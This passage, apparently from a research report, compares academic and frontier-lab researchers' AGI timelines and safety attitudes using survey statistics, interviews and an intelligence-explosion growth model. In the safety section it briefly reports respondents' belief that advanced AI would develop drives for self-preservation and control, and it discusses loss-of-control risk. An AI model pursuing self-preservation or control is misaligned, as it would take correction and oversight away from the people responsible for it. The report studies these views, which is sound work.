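Only some of the 369 people had received the HLMI question. The comparison by citations covers 229, so the check on workplace probably rested on about as many. If a fifth of them worked in industry, the smallest gap that the check would have found four times out of five is

2.8 × 34 × √(1/46 + 1/183) ≈ 16 years.

A ten-year gap could therefore easily have gone unnoticed. With a workplace label for all 1,714 people who answered the HLMI question, the smallest detectable gap would drop to about six years. For the 461 people in the 2022 survey, it would be about eleven. These figures are rough because they assume what share of respondents work in industry and that the spread of answers is the same throughout, but they suggest that "somewhat more aggressive" could describe a real gap of several years or no gap at all.

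If company researchers expected HLMI ten years sooner on average, and answers in each sector followed a bell curve with the 34-year spread, a randomly chosen company researcher would give an earlier date than a randomly chosen academic only about 58 times in 100. Respondents seem to know how much their colleagues' forecasts vary. When the team asked 671 people how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the timing of HLMI, 46% answered "a moderate amount" and another 10% "a lot".

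The region where respondents studied is the only characteristic that clearly predicts their HLMI dates. In 2023, people who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years sooner than everyone else, and in 2016 and 2022 people who studied in Asia also gave earlier dates than those who studied in North America. This difference could create a false gap between the sectors. If 60% of company respondents and 40% of academics had studied in Asia, region alone would make the company date about two years earlier. A comparison by sector would have to adjust for where people studied, and there is no sign that Jafari's did.

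### Why the AAAI survey is not a timeline

Articles often cite the survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence as proof that researchers expect AGI to take a long time. The survey, conducted for the association's 2025 report on the future of AI research, received 475 responses in total. About 67% of the respondents worked in academia and 19% in companies. Asked whether scaling up current approaches would produce AGI, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely.

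This question is about a method and contains no date. A researcher could doubt scaling but expect AGI soon by another route, or believe that scaling will work but take forty years because the necessary chips and power stations take time to build. The phrase "current approaches" is also vague. It may or may not include a new way of training the same kind of model, so a researcher's answer could change from one year to the next without any change in their views on AGI.

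We also can't tell from the overall percentage whether the sectors disagreed. If all 475 people answered the question, about 361 doubted that scaling would be enough and 114 did not. About 90 respondents worked in companies. They could all have been among the 114, in which case 94% of the other respondents were doubters and the sectors were almost completely opposed. They could also all have been doubters, compared with 70% of everyone else. Both extremes are unlikely, but the published total is consistent with either of them and with everything in between.

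Academics outnumbered company researchers by more than three to one, so the 76% mainly reflects academics' views. It shows that doubts about scaling were common among the society's respondents in early 2025.

### A panel whose forecasts can be scored

Forecasts of AGI can't be checked until AGI arrives or the predicted dates pass. The Forecasting Research Institute tries to address this by repeatedly asking the same people questions that can be settled sooner. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the design. The panel, known as LEAP, answers monthly surveys about what AI will be able to do, how widely people will use it and what effects it will have. Its experts include computer scientists, economists and technologists. The institute also surveys members of the public and, for comparison, "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions on other subjects.

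In June 2026, the institute published the panel's most recent AGI forecasts, collected in a survey in April and May, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most panellists will agree that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The definition requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

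The condition makes the 2050 date earlier than an unconditional forecast would be. A person who held both of the median expert's views would give AGI a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%) and would reach 50% only some years later. The ESPAI date of 2042 has no such condition, although it assumes that science continues undisturbed. ESPAI also covers physical work, which the LEAP definition mostly leaves out, so its date ought to be later. Some of the difference may come from the method, because a panel median is the middle person's answer, while ESPAI averages everyone's curves. As the example of Ana, Ben and Carla shows, a few people with strong views can shift an averaged curve a long way.

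The expert median combines forecasts from economists, who may have no more direct knowledge of new models than other well-informed people, and technologists who may work with those models every day. It is therefore not a date for either academia or industry, and it could be 2050 even if the two sectors held quite different views.

The panel's short-term forecasts have been too cautious so far. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), the institute concluded from recent results on benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This is limited evidence that the AGI dates are too late as well, because models can improve quickly on a test without coming much closer to doing every desk job, and experts may have foreseen the obstacles to AGI better than the test scores.

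Scored forecasts could also help with the disagreement between the sectors. A difference in AGI dates alone doesn't show whether company researchers know more or are just more optimistic. If they expect AGI sooner, they should also expect higher benchmark scores next year, and the results would soon show which sector's forecasts were more accurate.

### Who the author surveys miss

Company researchers who publish are less likely than academics to answer surveys. Grace and colleagues compared their 369 respondents with 589 non-respondents and found that people working in industry were 61% as common among the respondents as among the non-respondents. This was the largest difference they found. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were also less likely than average to take part.

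The team tried to avoid this kind of imbalance by describing the subject only as the future of AI progress, sending at least four reminders and offering $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes. The payment had raised the response rate in a pilot. But $50 probably appeals more to a PhD student than to a well-paid company researcher, so it may have drawn in more academics than company staff.

The effect on the overall date is probably small. Suppose 30% of nonrespondents worked in industry. The industry share would then be about 18% among respondents and 28% among everyone invited. If company researchers expected HLMI ten years sooner than academics, correcting for the difference would move the overall date by only one year.

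A comparison between the sectors is more vulnerable to response bias, because it depends on which company authors chose to answer. If those busiest with the newest models had no time for surveys, the industry date would mainly reflect their colleagues' views. The survey team found that only 7.6% of respondents had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive. This suggests that enthusiasts for the subject did not dominate the sample as a whole, but it doesn't show whether the company authors who answered were typical of company authors.

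The company staff who don't publish are a more serious omission. Statisticians can give more weight to a group that responds too rarely, but not to people who were never on the list of about 21,800 names that the 2023 team collected from papers.

A survey of published authors can misstate the views of a company's research staff. If a hypothetical company has 200 research staff, and the 40 who publish expect AGI in 2045 while the other 160 expect it in 2032, the survey will record 2045 for that company even if all 40 respond. The error could also run the other way, with publishing scientists expecting AGI sooner than the engineers who keep the systems running. Universities also have people who don't publish, such as first-year students, but publishing is a normal part of an academic job, while companies can decide not to let their staff publish results.

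A panel that chooses its members individually, as LEAP does, can include company staff who have never written a paper. But members must be willing to answer questions about AI every month, and their companies must let them.

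## Researchers at frontier labs compared with academics

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier labs, a group that author surveys tend to miss, and four others had done so earlier. Most of the seven saw a clear path to AI systems that do AI research. The nine academics were more divided, and several expected major obstacles. The study, which came out in March 2026, is probably the most direct comparison of lab staff with academics so far, but it is small, and its list of questions did not include one about when AGI would arrive.

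### Who took part, and the questions they answered

Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and 14% agreed to an interview. They spoke to academics, eleven current and former lab employees, three people from other companies, and two from nonprofits. All eleven lab employees were research scientists, so the interviews included none of the engineers who train the labs' models.

The team found seven participants by searching Google Scholar for phrases such as "recursive self-improvement" and writing to authors who had built tools for AI-assisted research or had argued for or against an intelligence explosion. Eight more had taken part in workshops at two machine-learning conferences in 2024, on subjects such as AI that writes code and models that improve themselves without human supervision. The other ten came through personal contacts. To find some of these, the team asked earlier participants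 to recommend people who might disagree with them. Others were connections from the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program, which trains alignment researchers and paid for the study.

This method brings in well-informed people, but they are not typical of their sectors. An academic who publishes on self-improving AI has probably thought about the idea more than most professors and may find it more plausible. Lab employees who know people in an alignment program may worry more than their coworkers. Field and colleagues don't report how each participant was recruited, so we can't tell whether the lab staff came mainly through personal contacts.

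Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes and had 14 core questions. Participants described how they expected AI to speed up AI research and development (R&D), and whether each speedup would lead to more. They also discussed *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and others in which AI goes from roughly AGI to superintelligence within a year. Later questions covered the risks, whether companies would release such systems or keep them for their own use, and "red lines" that should trigger a strong response from governments or developers.

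The interviewers told participants that they meant AI able to "meaningfully contribute to the development of frontier AI models". An earlier definition required the AI to be able to replace any remote R&D worker at a leading company, but the interviewers loosened it to avoid steering people towards one scenario. The looser wording makes the answers harder to compare. One researcher may imagine a much better coding assistant and expect few obstacles, while another imagines a system that replaces a whole research department and expects many, even if they agree completely about what AI will be able to do in 2030.

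### A clear path or major obstacles

The most important comparison is between participants' views of the route to automated AI research. Field and colleagues placed participants on a scale from "clear path" through "major obstacles" to unknown difficulties.

| Group | People | Where they mostly fell |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier labs | 7 | Clear path |
| Formerly at frontier labs | 4 | Mixed |
| Academia | 9 | Spread out, with several naming major obstacles |
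| Other industry and nonprofits | 5 | Major obstacles |

Lab researchers tended to think that steady improvement of existing methods would be enough. One saw no necessary limit except perhaps the supply of data. Academics more often thought that a conceptual breakthrough was needed first. A PhD student doubted that current language models could come up with an idea that changes the direction of the field, partly because even experts can't recognise such an idea in advance.

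But the same student expected AI systems to find significantly more efficient ways of pre-training models (the first and largest stage of training) within one or two years. Many people would count that as a large step towards automated research. A researcher can therefore give a sceptical answer about obstacles and still expect an impressive result soon, so the scale of path clarity can't be used as a measure of timelines.

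Participants from all the groups also agreed on much. Seventeen of the 25 described roughly the same sequence, in which AI becomes very good at programming and then takes over more and more of the research. Fifteen, including both optimists and sceptics, distinguished coming up with ideas from running experiments, and they often expected the ideas to be harder to automate.

Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only 16 participants were not academics, so at least four of the nine academics shared this view. A smaller number, most of them academics, had little concern about such automation but didn't rule it out.

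Doubts about explosive growth were also common, and sixteen transcripts contain technical reasons for them, such as limited computing power. At most nine of these transcripts came from academics, so at least seven came from other participants, at least two of whom must have been current or former lab researchers. Lab staff were more confident that AI would learn to do research, but some of them doubted that explosive growth would follow.

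The groups differed more clearly in how much they talked about the subject. All the lab researchers had engaged with these scenarios and said they regularly discussed them at work, whereas academics often said they had given them little thought. The interviewees' explanations for this included academic culture and what lab staff see on the job.

### Sorting people into positions

Severin Field conducted interviews, read the transcripts and was the only person to identify themes in them. There was no second reader, so it is unknown how often another person would have reached the same judgement.

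To compare the groups, the team used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to classify each participant's position from an anonymised transcript. The paper's example prompt, about whether companies would release their systems, includes the type of organisation the participant worked for. The team adapted similar prompts for the other comparisons. If those also included the employer type, the label "Frontier Lab" or "Academia" was in Claude's input when it classified ambiguous answers. A model trained on text full of bullish lab researchers and sceptical professors could then have exaggerated the differences between the groups. Removing the label would have been easy, although many transcripts would still have revealed the speaker's employer.

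The counts also depend on how answers are classified. Field and colleagues say in their abstract that 17 of the 25 expected companies or governments to keep advanced systems increasingly to themselves. In the body of the paper, they report that half of the 20 people who clearly addressed the question expected companies to keep such models internal. The two figures give quite different impressions, although the wording differs slightly and the larger count may include people with more qualified views.

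Even perfect classification would not make up for the small sample. Suppose six of the seven lab researchers and four of the nine academics had seen a clear path. The gap would look wide, at 86% against 44%, but if the two groups did not really differ, chance would still produce a split at least that uneven about one time in seven. Field and colleagues also deliberately looked for contrarians, which helped them collect arguments but makes it impossible to estimate how common each view is. They make no claim about a consensus among AI researchers.

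Participants generally reported that colleagues at similar institutions shared their views. This makes the divide somewhat more believable, since each lab researcher was describing more people than the study could interview. But this evidence is second-hand, and people may misjudge their colleagues, especially those who stay quiet about their doubts.

### Company forecasts are not staff forecasts

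The leaders of frontier labs have predicted much earlier dates for AGI than most outside experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* summarises their predictions as human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. But Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in August 2025 that something we could reasonably call AGI might come in five to ten years, possibly towards the lower end.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue that AI is on track to automate most AI R&D, and possibly all of it, within a few years. Their co-authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They write that "some tentative extrapolations" point to AI completing months-long research projects by mid-2028. The extrapolations extend a trend measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, in which the length of tasks AI can complete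 has doubled about every three months since 2024.

One of Field's lab researchers had made a similar calculation in 2025, assuming a doubling every four months. The researcher thought about five more doublings would bring AI to tasks that take a person 40 hours, which implies spring 2027. This is the closest thing to a dated forecast from a lab employee in the published interviews, but it is about the length of tasks, not when AGI will arrive.

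Chan and colleagues also collect the companies' figures on their own use of AI. Anthropic reports that AI's share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. By Anthropic's own measure, the share of its R&D work that AI carried out with only broad human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. AI arguably already contributes to frontier research by the loose definition in Field's interviews. However, these figures describe present work, and two employees who accept them could still disagree by twenty years about when AGI will arrive.

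The expert panel expects slower AI progress than the lab leaders do. In the panel's first survey, the average expert gave a 23% chance that by 2030 the world would most resemble the "rapid" scenario, the one closest to some of the leaders' claims. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the median expert gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039, or about 20% after allowing for the possibility that it doesn't come before 2100. Several leaders expect something at least comparable to AGI ten years earlier.

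On one narrow measure, recent evidence favours those who expect faster progress. The same experts' median forecast for the longest software task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so most of the progress expected for the year had happened in under three weeks.

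An executive's prediction is a poor guide to what the staff think. Executives speak to investors, customers and governments. The start-up founder in Field's study pointed out that labs have to raise enormous sums every year and manage their investors' expectations, and other sceptical participants thought this encouraged companies to exaggerate. Even a sincere executive may hold an opinion that is unusual within the company.

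A company target is even harder to read as a forecast, because it is a decision about what to work on. Managers might set a target for 2028 that they think has a 30% chance of success, because they prefer an ambitious target even if they reach it late. An employee working towards it could think there is a 50% chance of reaching it by 2032. Staff might also expect AGI sooner than their employer is willing to say in public. Without asking them, we can't tell whether the company's target is earlier or later than the date they expect.

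Nobody appears to have published a poll of when staff at the five frontier labs expect AGI, but smaller organisations have polled their own employees. Conjecture (2023), a London AI safety start-up, received 23 responses in April 2023. Eighteen included a usable date, and most of these were either 2030 or 2035. A public Metaculus forecast of 2031 may have influenced the answers. In an informal poll at METR, more than half of the staff put their median date for AGI before the end of 2030, with AGI defined as AI that could automate 95% of the fully remote jobs of 2023.

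Neither organisation is a frontier lab. Both attract people who take advanced AI seriously, so short timelines among their staff are unsurprising. Conjecture's poll is also old, and *Shrinking AGI timelines*, 80,000 Hours' review of forecasts by five kinds of expert, found that every group had moved to earlier dates in recent years. Its author considered none of the forecasts especially reliable.

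### Researchers who don't fit the pattern

LeCun was still at Meta, one of the five frontier labs, when Fortune (2025) quoted his doubts about scaling. He was criticising a method rather than predicting when AGI would arrive, but few people would expect that opinion from a researcher at a frontier lab.

Less famous lab researchers also depart from the stereotype. One of Field's participants expected automation to be gradual and objected to the idea that somebody would get it working on a single day. Another said that AI research might become automated in the near term and turn out to be "not that big of a deal".

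One professor told Field they saw no obstacle to automating what a PhD student does. The professor imagined that AI could search through an enormous number of possible training decisions if it had enough computing power and a feedback loop on its own performance. Another professor, at a university in China, expected companies to remove people from the research process once people became the bottleneck.

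Chan and colleagues' paper, published in September 2026, is a more public collaboration between the sectors. Of its 22 authors, 13 list a university and four list a company; the economist Anton Korinek lists both. Hinton, Bengio, Andrew Barto of the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft all signed it. Chan and colleagues think the early evidence makes an intelligence explosion possible, in which years of advances would take months or less.

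The argument turns on whether research gets harder faster than the automated workforce grows. Let A be the quality of AI software and E the amount of research labour. Chan and colleagues assume that

dA/dt = A^(1 − β) × E^λ.

A higher λ means that extra labour brings more progress, and a higher β means that new ideas become harder to find as software improves. Once AI does all the research, better software is equivalent to more or better researchers, so E grows in proportion to A in the model. The percentage growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ − β). That rate rises over time if λ is larger than β and falls if λ is smaller.

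Across three areas of AI research, λ averages 1.40 and β averages 1.01. With these values, each doubling of A takes about 76% as long as the previous one. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and by then software is improving more than ten times as fast as at the start. If β instead exceeded λ by the same amount, each doubling would take 31% longer than the last, so progress would slow down even though AI did all the work.

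A researcher can therefore expect full automation of AI research within a few years and still reject an intelligence explosion. The data are inconclusive because in two of the three areas, the 90% range for the ratio λ/β includes values below 1, where progress slows. The calculation also leaves out limits on computing power and data. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that software alone could not cause an explosion if experiments need proportionally more computing power as the largest models grow. Eleven of Field's interviewees had discussed computing power as a possible constraint, although some thought engineers could deal with it.

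A joint paper doesn't show how common its authors' views are in either sector, because people who thought its premise absurd would not have signed it. Its wording is also cautious enough for researchers with quite different timelines to sign. It does show that holding a university post doesn't necessarily make a researcher dismiss the possibility of rapid progress.

### Frontier labs or industry as a whole

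In Field's study, the researchers at big technology companies and start-ups mostly named major obstacles, as many academics did, and so differed from the frontier lab researchers. Their answers fit a divide in timelines between frontier labs and everyone else better than one between companies and universities. But there were only three of them, far too few to establish the point, and the results group them with two nonprofit researchers.

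*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, with a larger sample of 339 experts, also found only small differences between computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy specialists. These differences were rarely statistically significant. Of 408 comparisons between pairs of these groups, 32 were significant at the 5% level, compared with about 20 expected by chance alone.

Neither group in the panel's comparison comes from a single sector, and only 41 of the 76 computer scientists were professors. Still, with so many questions, a large gap between industry as a whole and the mostly academic computer scientists should have been visible. The forecasts covered topics such as AI's use at work and its performance in mathematics, but not AGI dates, which the institute asked the panel for only after publishing this comparison.

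A gap between researchers at frontier labs and the rest of industry could easily go unnoticed in the same data. Twenty of the 76 industry members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. If those 20 put the probability of rapid progress 20 percentage points higher than other industry members did, the industry average would rise by only about five points. A 60-point difference would raise it by about 16 and would be hard to miss. The panel's results are therefore also evidence against an enormous gap, but they are consistent with a moderate one.

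All five labs in Field's study belong to American companies, so some of the apparent effect of working at a frontier lab may come from working in or near Silicon Valley. The professor at the Chinese university described AI companies in China as focused on applications and on making money, and a PhD student contrasted European attitudes with those of Silicon Valley. A study that included the leading Chinese developers could help to separate the effect of working at a frontier lab from the effect of location.

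Researchers outside the frontier labs also differ among themselves. The METR poll suggests that some nonprofits employ many people with short timelines, and the four former lab researchers had mixed views about the path to automation. The divide is more likely to be between frontier labs and most other employers than between industry and academia, but its size in years is unknown. The Forecasting Research Institute could begin to measure it by publishing the AGI dates given by its panel members at the leading companies alongside those given by the professors on its panel.

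## What each group says about alignment and safety

Surveys have found no consistent difference between academics and company researchers in what they say about AI safety. The two groups report similar knowledge of it and give it similar priority. Which group seems more worried depends on the question. As with timelines, these surveys probably include too few people from frontier labs to show whether those labs are an exception.

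### Familiarity with AI safety, and support for it

In the 2019 survey behind *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang and colleagues had conference authors rate their familiarity with AI safety on a scale from 0 to 4. The 217 academics averaged 2.22 and the 77 company researchers 2.31, both a little above the midpoint. The standard errors were 0.07 and 0.11, so the gap of 0.09 has a standard error of

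√(0.07² + 0.11²) ≈ 0.13.

The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.17 points in the academics' favour to 0.35 points in industry's. Chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about half the time. The interval is narrow enough to exclude a big difference, which makes this stronger evidence than Gates's interviews. If company researchers did know more about AI safety in 2019, their lead was probably no more than about a third of a point.

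Respondents rated their own knowledge of AI safety, a term used here even more broadly than in the ESPAI surveys. A researcher who had spent years making image classifiers more reliable might therefore claim to know AI safety well without having read about misaligned AGI. Gates's interviewees were much more likely to have heard of AI safety than of AI alignment, so equal familiarity with AI safety doesn't guarantee equal familiarity with alignment.

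Zhang and colleagues also asked how much priority AI safety should have. They used a regression, which estimates how answers vary with each characteristic of the respondents when the others are held constant. The coefficients for the two sectors were −0.154 and −0.162, a difference of 0.008. Such a close match is partly luck, because the margin of error on the difference would be about 0.25 points in either direction if answers about priority varied as much as the familiarity ratings did and about as many people gave them.

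Answers to the ESPAI question about the priority of safety research are harder to compare across sectors, because respondents judge priority relative to the present level of research. Someone at a company with a large safety team sees a good deal of this work and may think the present level is about right, while a professor whose department does none may want more. The professor would seem to favor safety research more even if both wanted the same amount of it.

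The combined ESPAI results show little sign that shorter timelines go with more support for safety research. Grace and colleagues found that between 2022 and 2023 the forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, but the share of respondents who wanted society to give safety research more priority rose only slightly. Safety research may have grown in that time, so respondents who gave the same answer in both years could have wanted more of it in absolute terms. Still, a sector whose timelines were ten years shorter would not necessarily support safety research much more.

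### Two accounts of the same answers about risk

Claims about which sector worries more usually rely on the 2022 ESPAI survey, but two summaries of its results appear to contradict each other. In *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, Jafari reported that academics were significantly more concerned about existential risk than company researchers were, while company researchers were significantly more concerned about human inability to control AI. Gates, who used Jafari's graphs, wrote that people in industry were more worried about AI risk than people in academia.

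Jafari compared answers to three questions about risk:

| Question | What respondents estimated |
|---|---|
| HLMI | The chance that HLMI, if it ever exists, will be extremely bad for humanity in the long run |
| Extinction | The chance that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power |
| Control | The chance of the same outcome as a result of "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" |

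Anyone who answered 5% or more counted as concerned.

Most of the contradiction arises because Gates's notes on sector cite only one of Jafari's two findings, the result for the control question, on which industry was the more worried group. The general statement about industry therefore omits the finding that points the other way. Gates also said that the results had not been independently verified. Jafari's version describes the survey better.

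Academics could be more concerned than industry researchers on the HLMI question and less concerned on the control question without being inconsistent, because only the HLMI question tells respondents to assume that HLMI will exist. Suppose that the only danger is losing control of HLMI, and that researchers count as concerned if they put the risk at 5% or more. Suppose also that 60 out of 100 academics think HLMI has a 40% chance of arriving and a 10% chance of being disastrous if it does, which makes the overall risk 4%. If 50 out of 100 company researchers put these chances at 90% and 6%, their overall risk is 5.4%. If everyone else sees no danger, 60 academics and 50 company researchers will count as concerned on the HLMI question, but no academics and 50 company researchers will on the control question.

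The wording could also have affected the results in less logical ways. Extinction caused by losing control of AI is one form of extinction caused by AI, so it can't be the more likely of the two. Yet AI Impacts, which put the two questions to different random subsets of respondents, reported a median answer of 10% to the control question and 5% to the extinction question. A cut-off of 5% equals the median answer to the extinction question, so many people were right on the boundary. If some of them had answered 4%, they would have counted as unconcerned, although their opinions would hardly have changed.

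The word "significantly" in Jafari's summary also calls for caution, because it may mean only that the error bars did not overlap. If so, chance alone would produce such a result about one time in six on each question, and about four times in ten on at least one of the three questions. The samples were also small. If 150 people answered a question and 30 of them worked in industry, the survey could reliably detect only a gap of about 29 percentage points or more.

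Career stage is another possible explanation for the academics' greater concern about existential risk. Jafari found that researchers with up to five years' experience thought HLMI riskier than their seniors did, and many academics in such surveys are PhD students. Sector was also not among the main characteristics that Jafari linked to sympathy for alignment research, which were being early in one's career, having a first degree from North America and having thought a lot about HLMI or its effects on society.

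The 2022 answers therefore don't show that either sector worries more about AI. At most, they suggest that company researchers took loss of control more seriously, and even that result needs repeating with a larger sample.

### When AGI should be built

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with a background in machine learning or AI safety. ("P(doom)" is shorthand for the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI.) The survey asked when "we should build AGI", with options ranging from never to as fast as possible. An engineer who expects AGI in three years might still choose "never". Because the answers are preferences rather than forecasts, they don't show which sector expects AGI sooner.

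Field reports that safety researchers mostly chose "eventually, but not soon", while industry professionals varied more, "with 36 preferring rapid development". The 36 can't be a number of people. Industry made up only 16.3% of respondents, and each of its average scores equals a whole number divided by 14 (2.93, for example, is 41/14), so the group probably had 14 members with usable answers. If 36 is a percentage, it represents five of them.

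Participants also rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the average scores for six of these.

| Statement | Academics | Industry | Safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 3.18 | 2.93 | 1.86 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 2.40 | 2.29 | 3.57 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 3.09 | 3.50 | 2.57 |
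| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 3.27 | 3.57 | 1.57 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.29 | 1.86 | 2.14 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 3.95 | 3.71 | 4.71 |

The academic averages are consistent with a group of 55 people. Individual answers typically varied by about 1.2 points, so a gap between 14 industry respondents and 55 academics would have to be about one point to be detected reliably. The widest gap on any of the nine statements was 0.43 points, with industry respondents disagreeing more strongly than academics that safety work wastes time.

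Safety researchers differed from academics and industry researchers much more than those two groups differed from each other. On whether catastrophic risks are overstated, they scored 1.7 points below academics and 2 points below industry researchers, though these averages probably include only seven safety researchers. This is unsurprising, since Field recruited most of them from a fellowship in AI safety at Cambridge. But it suggests that whether someone works on safety predicts their opinions much better than whether they work at a university.

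Field found that industry respondents were no more confident than academics that existing methods could lead to AGI. The AAAI survey included a similar question about scaling up current approaches, but its headline figure combined the sectors. Field's result comes from a very small group, but it is some evidence that such doubts are as common in industry at large as at universities.

Industry respondents were also the most likely to say that catastrophic risks are overstated and the least likely to call safety work a waste of time. The pattern could be due to chance, but it would make sense for engineers who aren't especially worried about catastrophe but value safety work because it makes their products dependable.

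In Field's survey, 30% of academics and 33% of all respondents had never heard of the alignment problem or knew only the name. For "instrumental convergence", the idea behind Gates's second argument about risk, the figures were 70% and 63%. Yet 51% of all respondents agreed that advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control. Many of them must have accepted the idea without being familiar with the term, so questions about terminology may underestimate how many researchers take it seriously.

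Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk comes more from unfamiliarity with the alignment literature than from disagreement with it. People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23, accounting for about 5% of the variation). The causation could also run the other way, with people reading about alignment because they were already worried.

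In an experiment within Field's survey, each participant read one of four short texts, assigned at random. Three were warnings, by Stuart Russell, the software engineer Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a news article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Opinions barely changed, whichever text people read. This doesn't suggest that sceptics would change their minds once they heard the arguments, though the reading took only a few minutes and only 87 people got past this stage.

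### The one thing that worries researchers most

A much larger survey found that academics and company researchers were about equally likely to name existential risk as their main worry. A team at University College London (UCL) ran it in June and July 2024, and *Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025) presented the first results. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method in detail. The team invited 99,516 researchers with papers posted since 2020 on a preprint site popular with company researchers, and used 4,260 responses. Of the respondents, 77% worked at universities or research organisations and 23% in industry or government.

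The team asked respondents an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories, with up to three categories per answer. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and job loss (7.1%). Existential risk accounted for 3.4%, less than either public misunderstanding of AI or exaggerated claims about it.

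Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, reports that the share naming existential risk was consistent between academia and industry. We can estimate how large a difference the survey would have noticed. If 23% of the written answers came from industry or government, that is about 855 people, against 2,863 at universities and research organisations. The smallest gap that the survey would find four times out of five is

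2.8 × √[0.034 × 0.966 × (1/855 + 1/2,863)] ≈ 0.02,

or two percentage points, and slightly more without the government employees. If 3% of academics and 6% of company researchers had named existential risk, the survey would very probably have shown it. No other comparison of worry by sector is nearly as precise.

O'Donovan and colleagues had expected sectors to differ, since companies and universities give their staff different incentives. The survey found a difference on training data, a subject in which companies have an obvious interest. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* reports that 25% of respondents in the AI industry thought companies should be free to train models on any publicly available data. Academics were closer to the British public, 20% of whom agreed, and were even more likely than the public to say that companies should need the creator's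 explicit permission.

Some respondents outside the 3.4% who named existential risk were also thinking about advanced AI. Another 4.0% named alignment and control, 2.0% the development of superintelligent or sentient systems, 1.6% safety in general and 1.0% a loss of human agency. One respondent in the safety category wrote that AGI is approaching and "we are not ready". These categories and existential risk add up to 12%, but the true share is lower if some answers belong to more than one category. Karanam's comparison between the sectors covers only existential risk, so the sectors could still differ on alignment.

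Researchers who name one worry may also have others. Someone who gives human extinction a 5% chance may still worry most about misinformation, because it is already happening. Far more researchers express concern when they respond to a specific statement about catastrophe. In the 2022 NLP Community Metasurvey, a poll of language technology researchers, 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as an all-out nuclear war. That figure also combines academics and company researchers.

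O'Donovan and colleagues criticise the ESPAI surveys for asking researchers to put a probability on extinction, which they think conceals how uncertain and varied researchers' views are. This is a fair criticism, because a question that mentions extinction makes people consider something they might not have raised themselves. But O'Donovan and colleagues' own question doesn't capture a respondent's second concern. It measures what is foremost in people's minds, while the ESPAI question measures how seriously they take a danger once it is mentioned. Academic and industry researchers could therefore give similar answers to one question and different answers to the other.

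According to Tech Brew, 51% of UCL's respondents thought that AI research would inevitably lead to AGI, at some unspecified date, and 24% disagreed. Those who thought it inevitable were more likely to favour fast development and to see more benefits than risks. In Gates's interviews, by contrast, the people who expected AGI soonest were the most interested in alignment research. So if company researchers do expect AGI sooner, they could be either more or less worried about it than academics are.

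Like the other surveys, this one can't show whether frontier-lab staff are an exception. The answers are also more than two years old and predate the first reasoning models (which work through a problem step by step before answering), which came out later in 2024. Some respondents may now have a different main worry.

### Trust in companies, and a letter from their employees

The sectors differ more clearly over whether companies can be trusted with AI. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which surveyed 1,013 experts, reports that those at colleges and universities are much more likely than those in industry to lack confidence that companies will use AI responsibly. O'Donovan and colleagues note that the surveyed experts shared the public's desire for more regulation but were more optimistic about the technology.

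Distrust of companies differs from fear of misaligned AI. A professor may think that today's systems do exactly what their owners want, and that the owners are the problem. A company researcher may fully trust their employer's intentions and still doubt that anyone knows how to control a much more capable system. In UCL's survey, 3.9% of answers mentioned the concentration of power and 3.2% the profit motive, each about as common as alignment and control. Pew's result therefore supports the view that academics are more critical of the industry, but not that they are more interested in alignment research.

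Researchers' ratings of companies' conduct are hard to separate from their own jobs. Company staff are partly rating themselves and their colleagues, and those who distrust their employer most may already have left. Academics have less to lose by being critical, though some compete with companies for staff and computing power.

Some company employees are publicly critical. In July 2026, a group of them published the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", which is evidence of concern about AI inside the companies. We can't tell from it how common that concern is, because the signatories chose to sign. Colleagues who didn't sign may have disagreed, feared for their jobs or never seen the letter. To compare the sectors, we would have to show the same text to random samples of company and academic researchers and let them answer anonymously.

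Signing such a letter also does not show an interest in alignment research. An engineer could want companies to slow down without wanting to leave their current work. An alignment researcher could refuse to sign because they think the newest models are the best ones to study.

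## Who does alignment research, and what keeps others out

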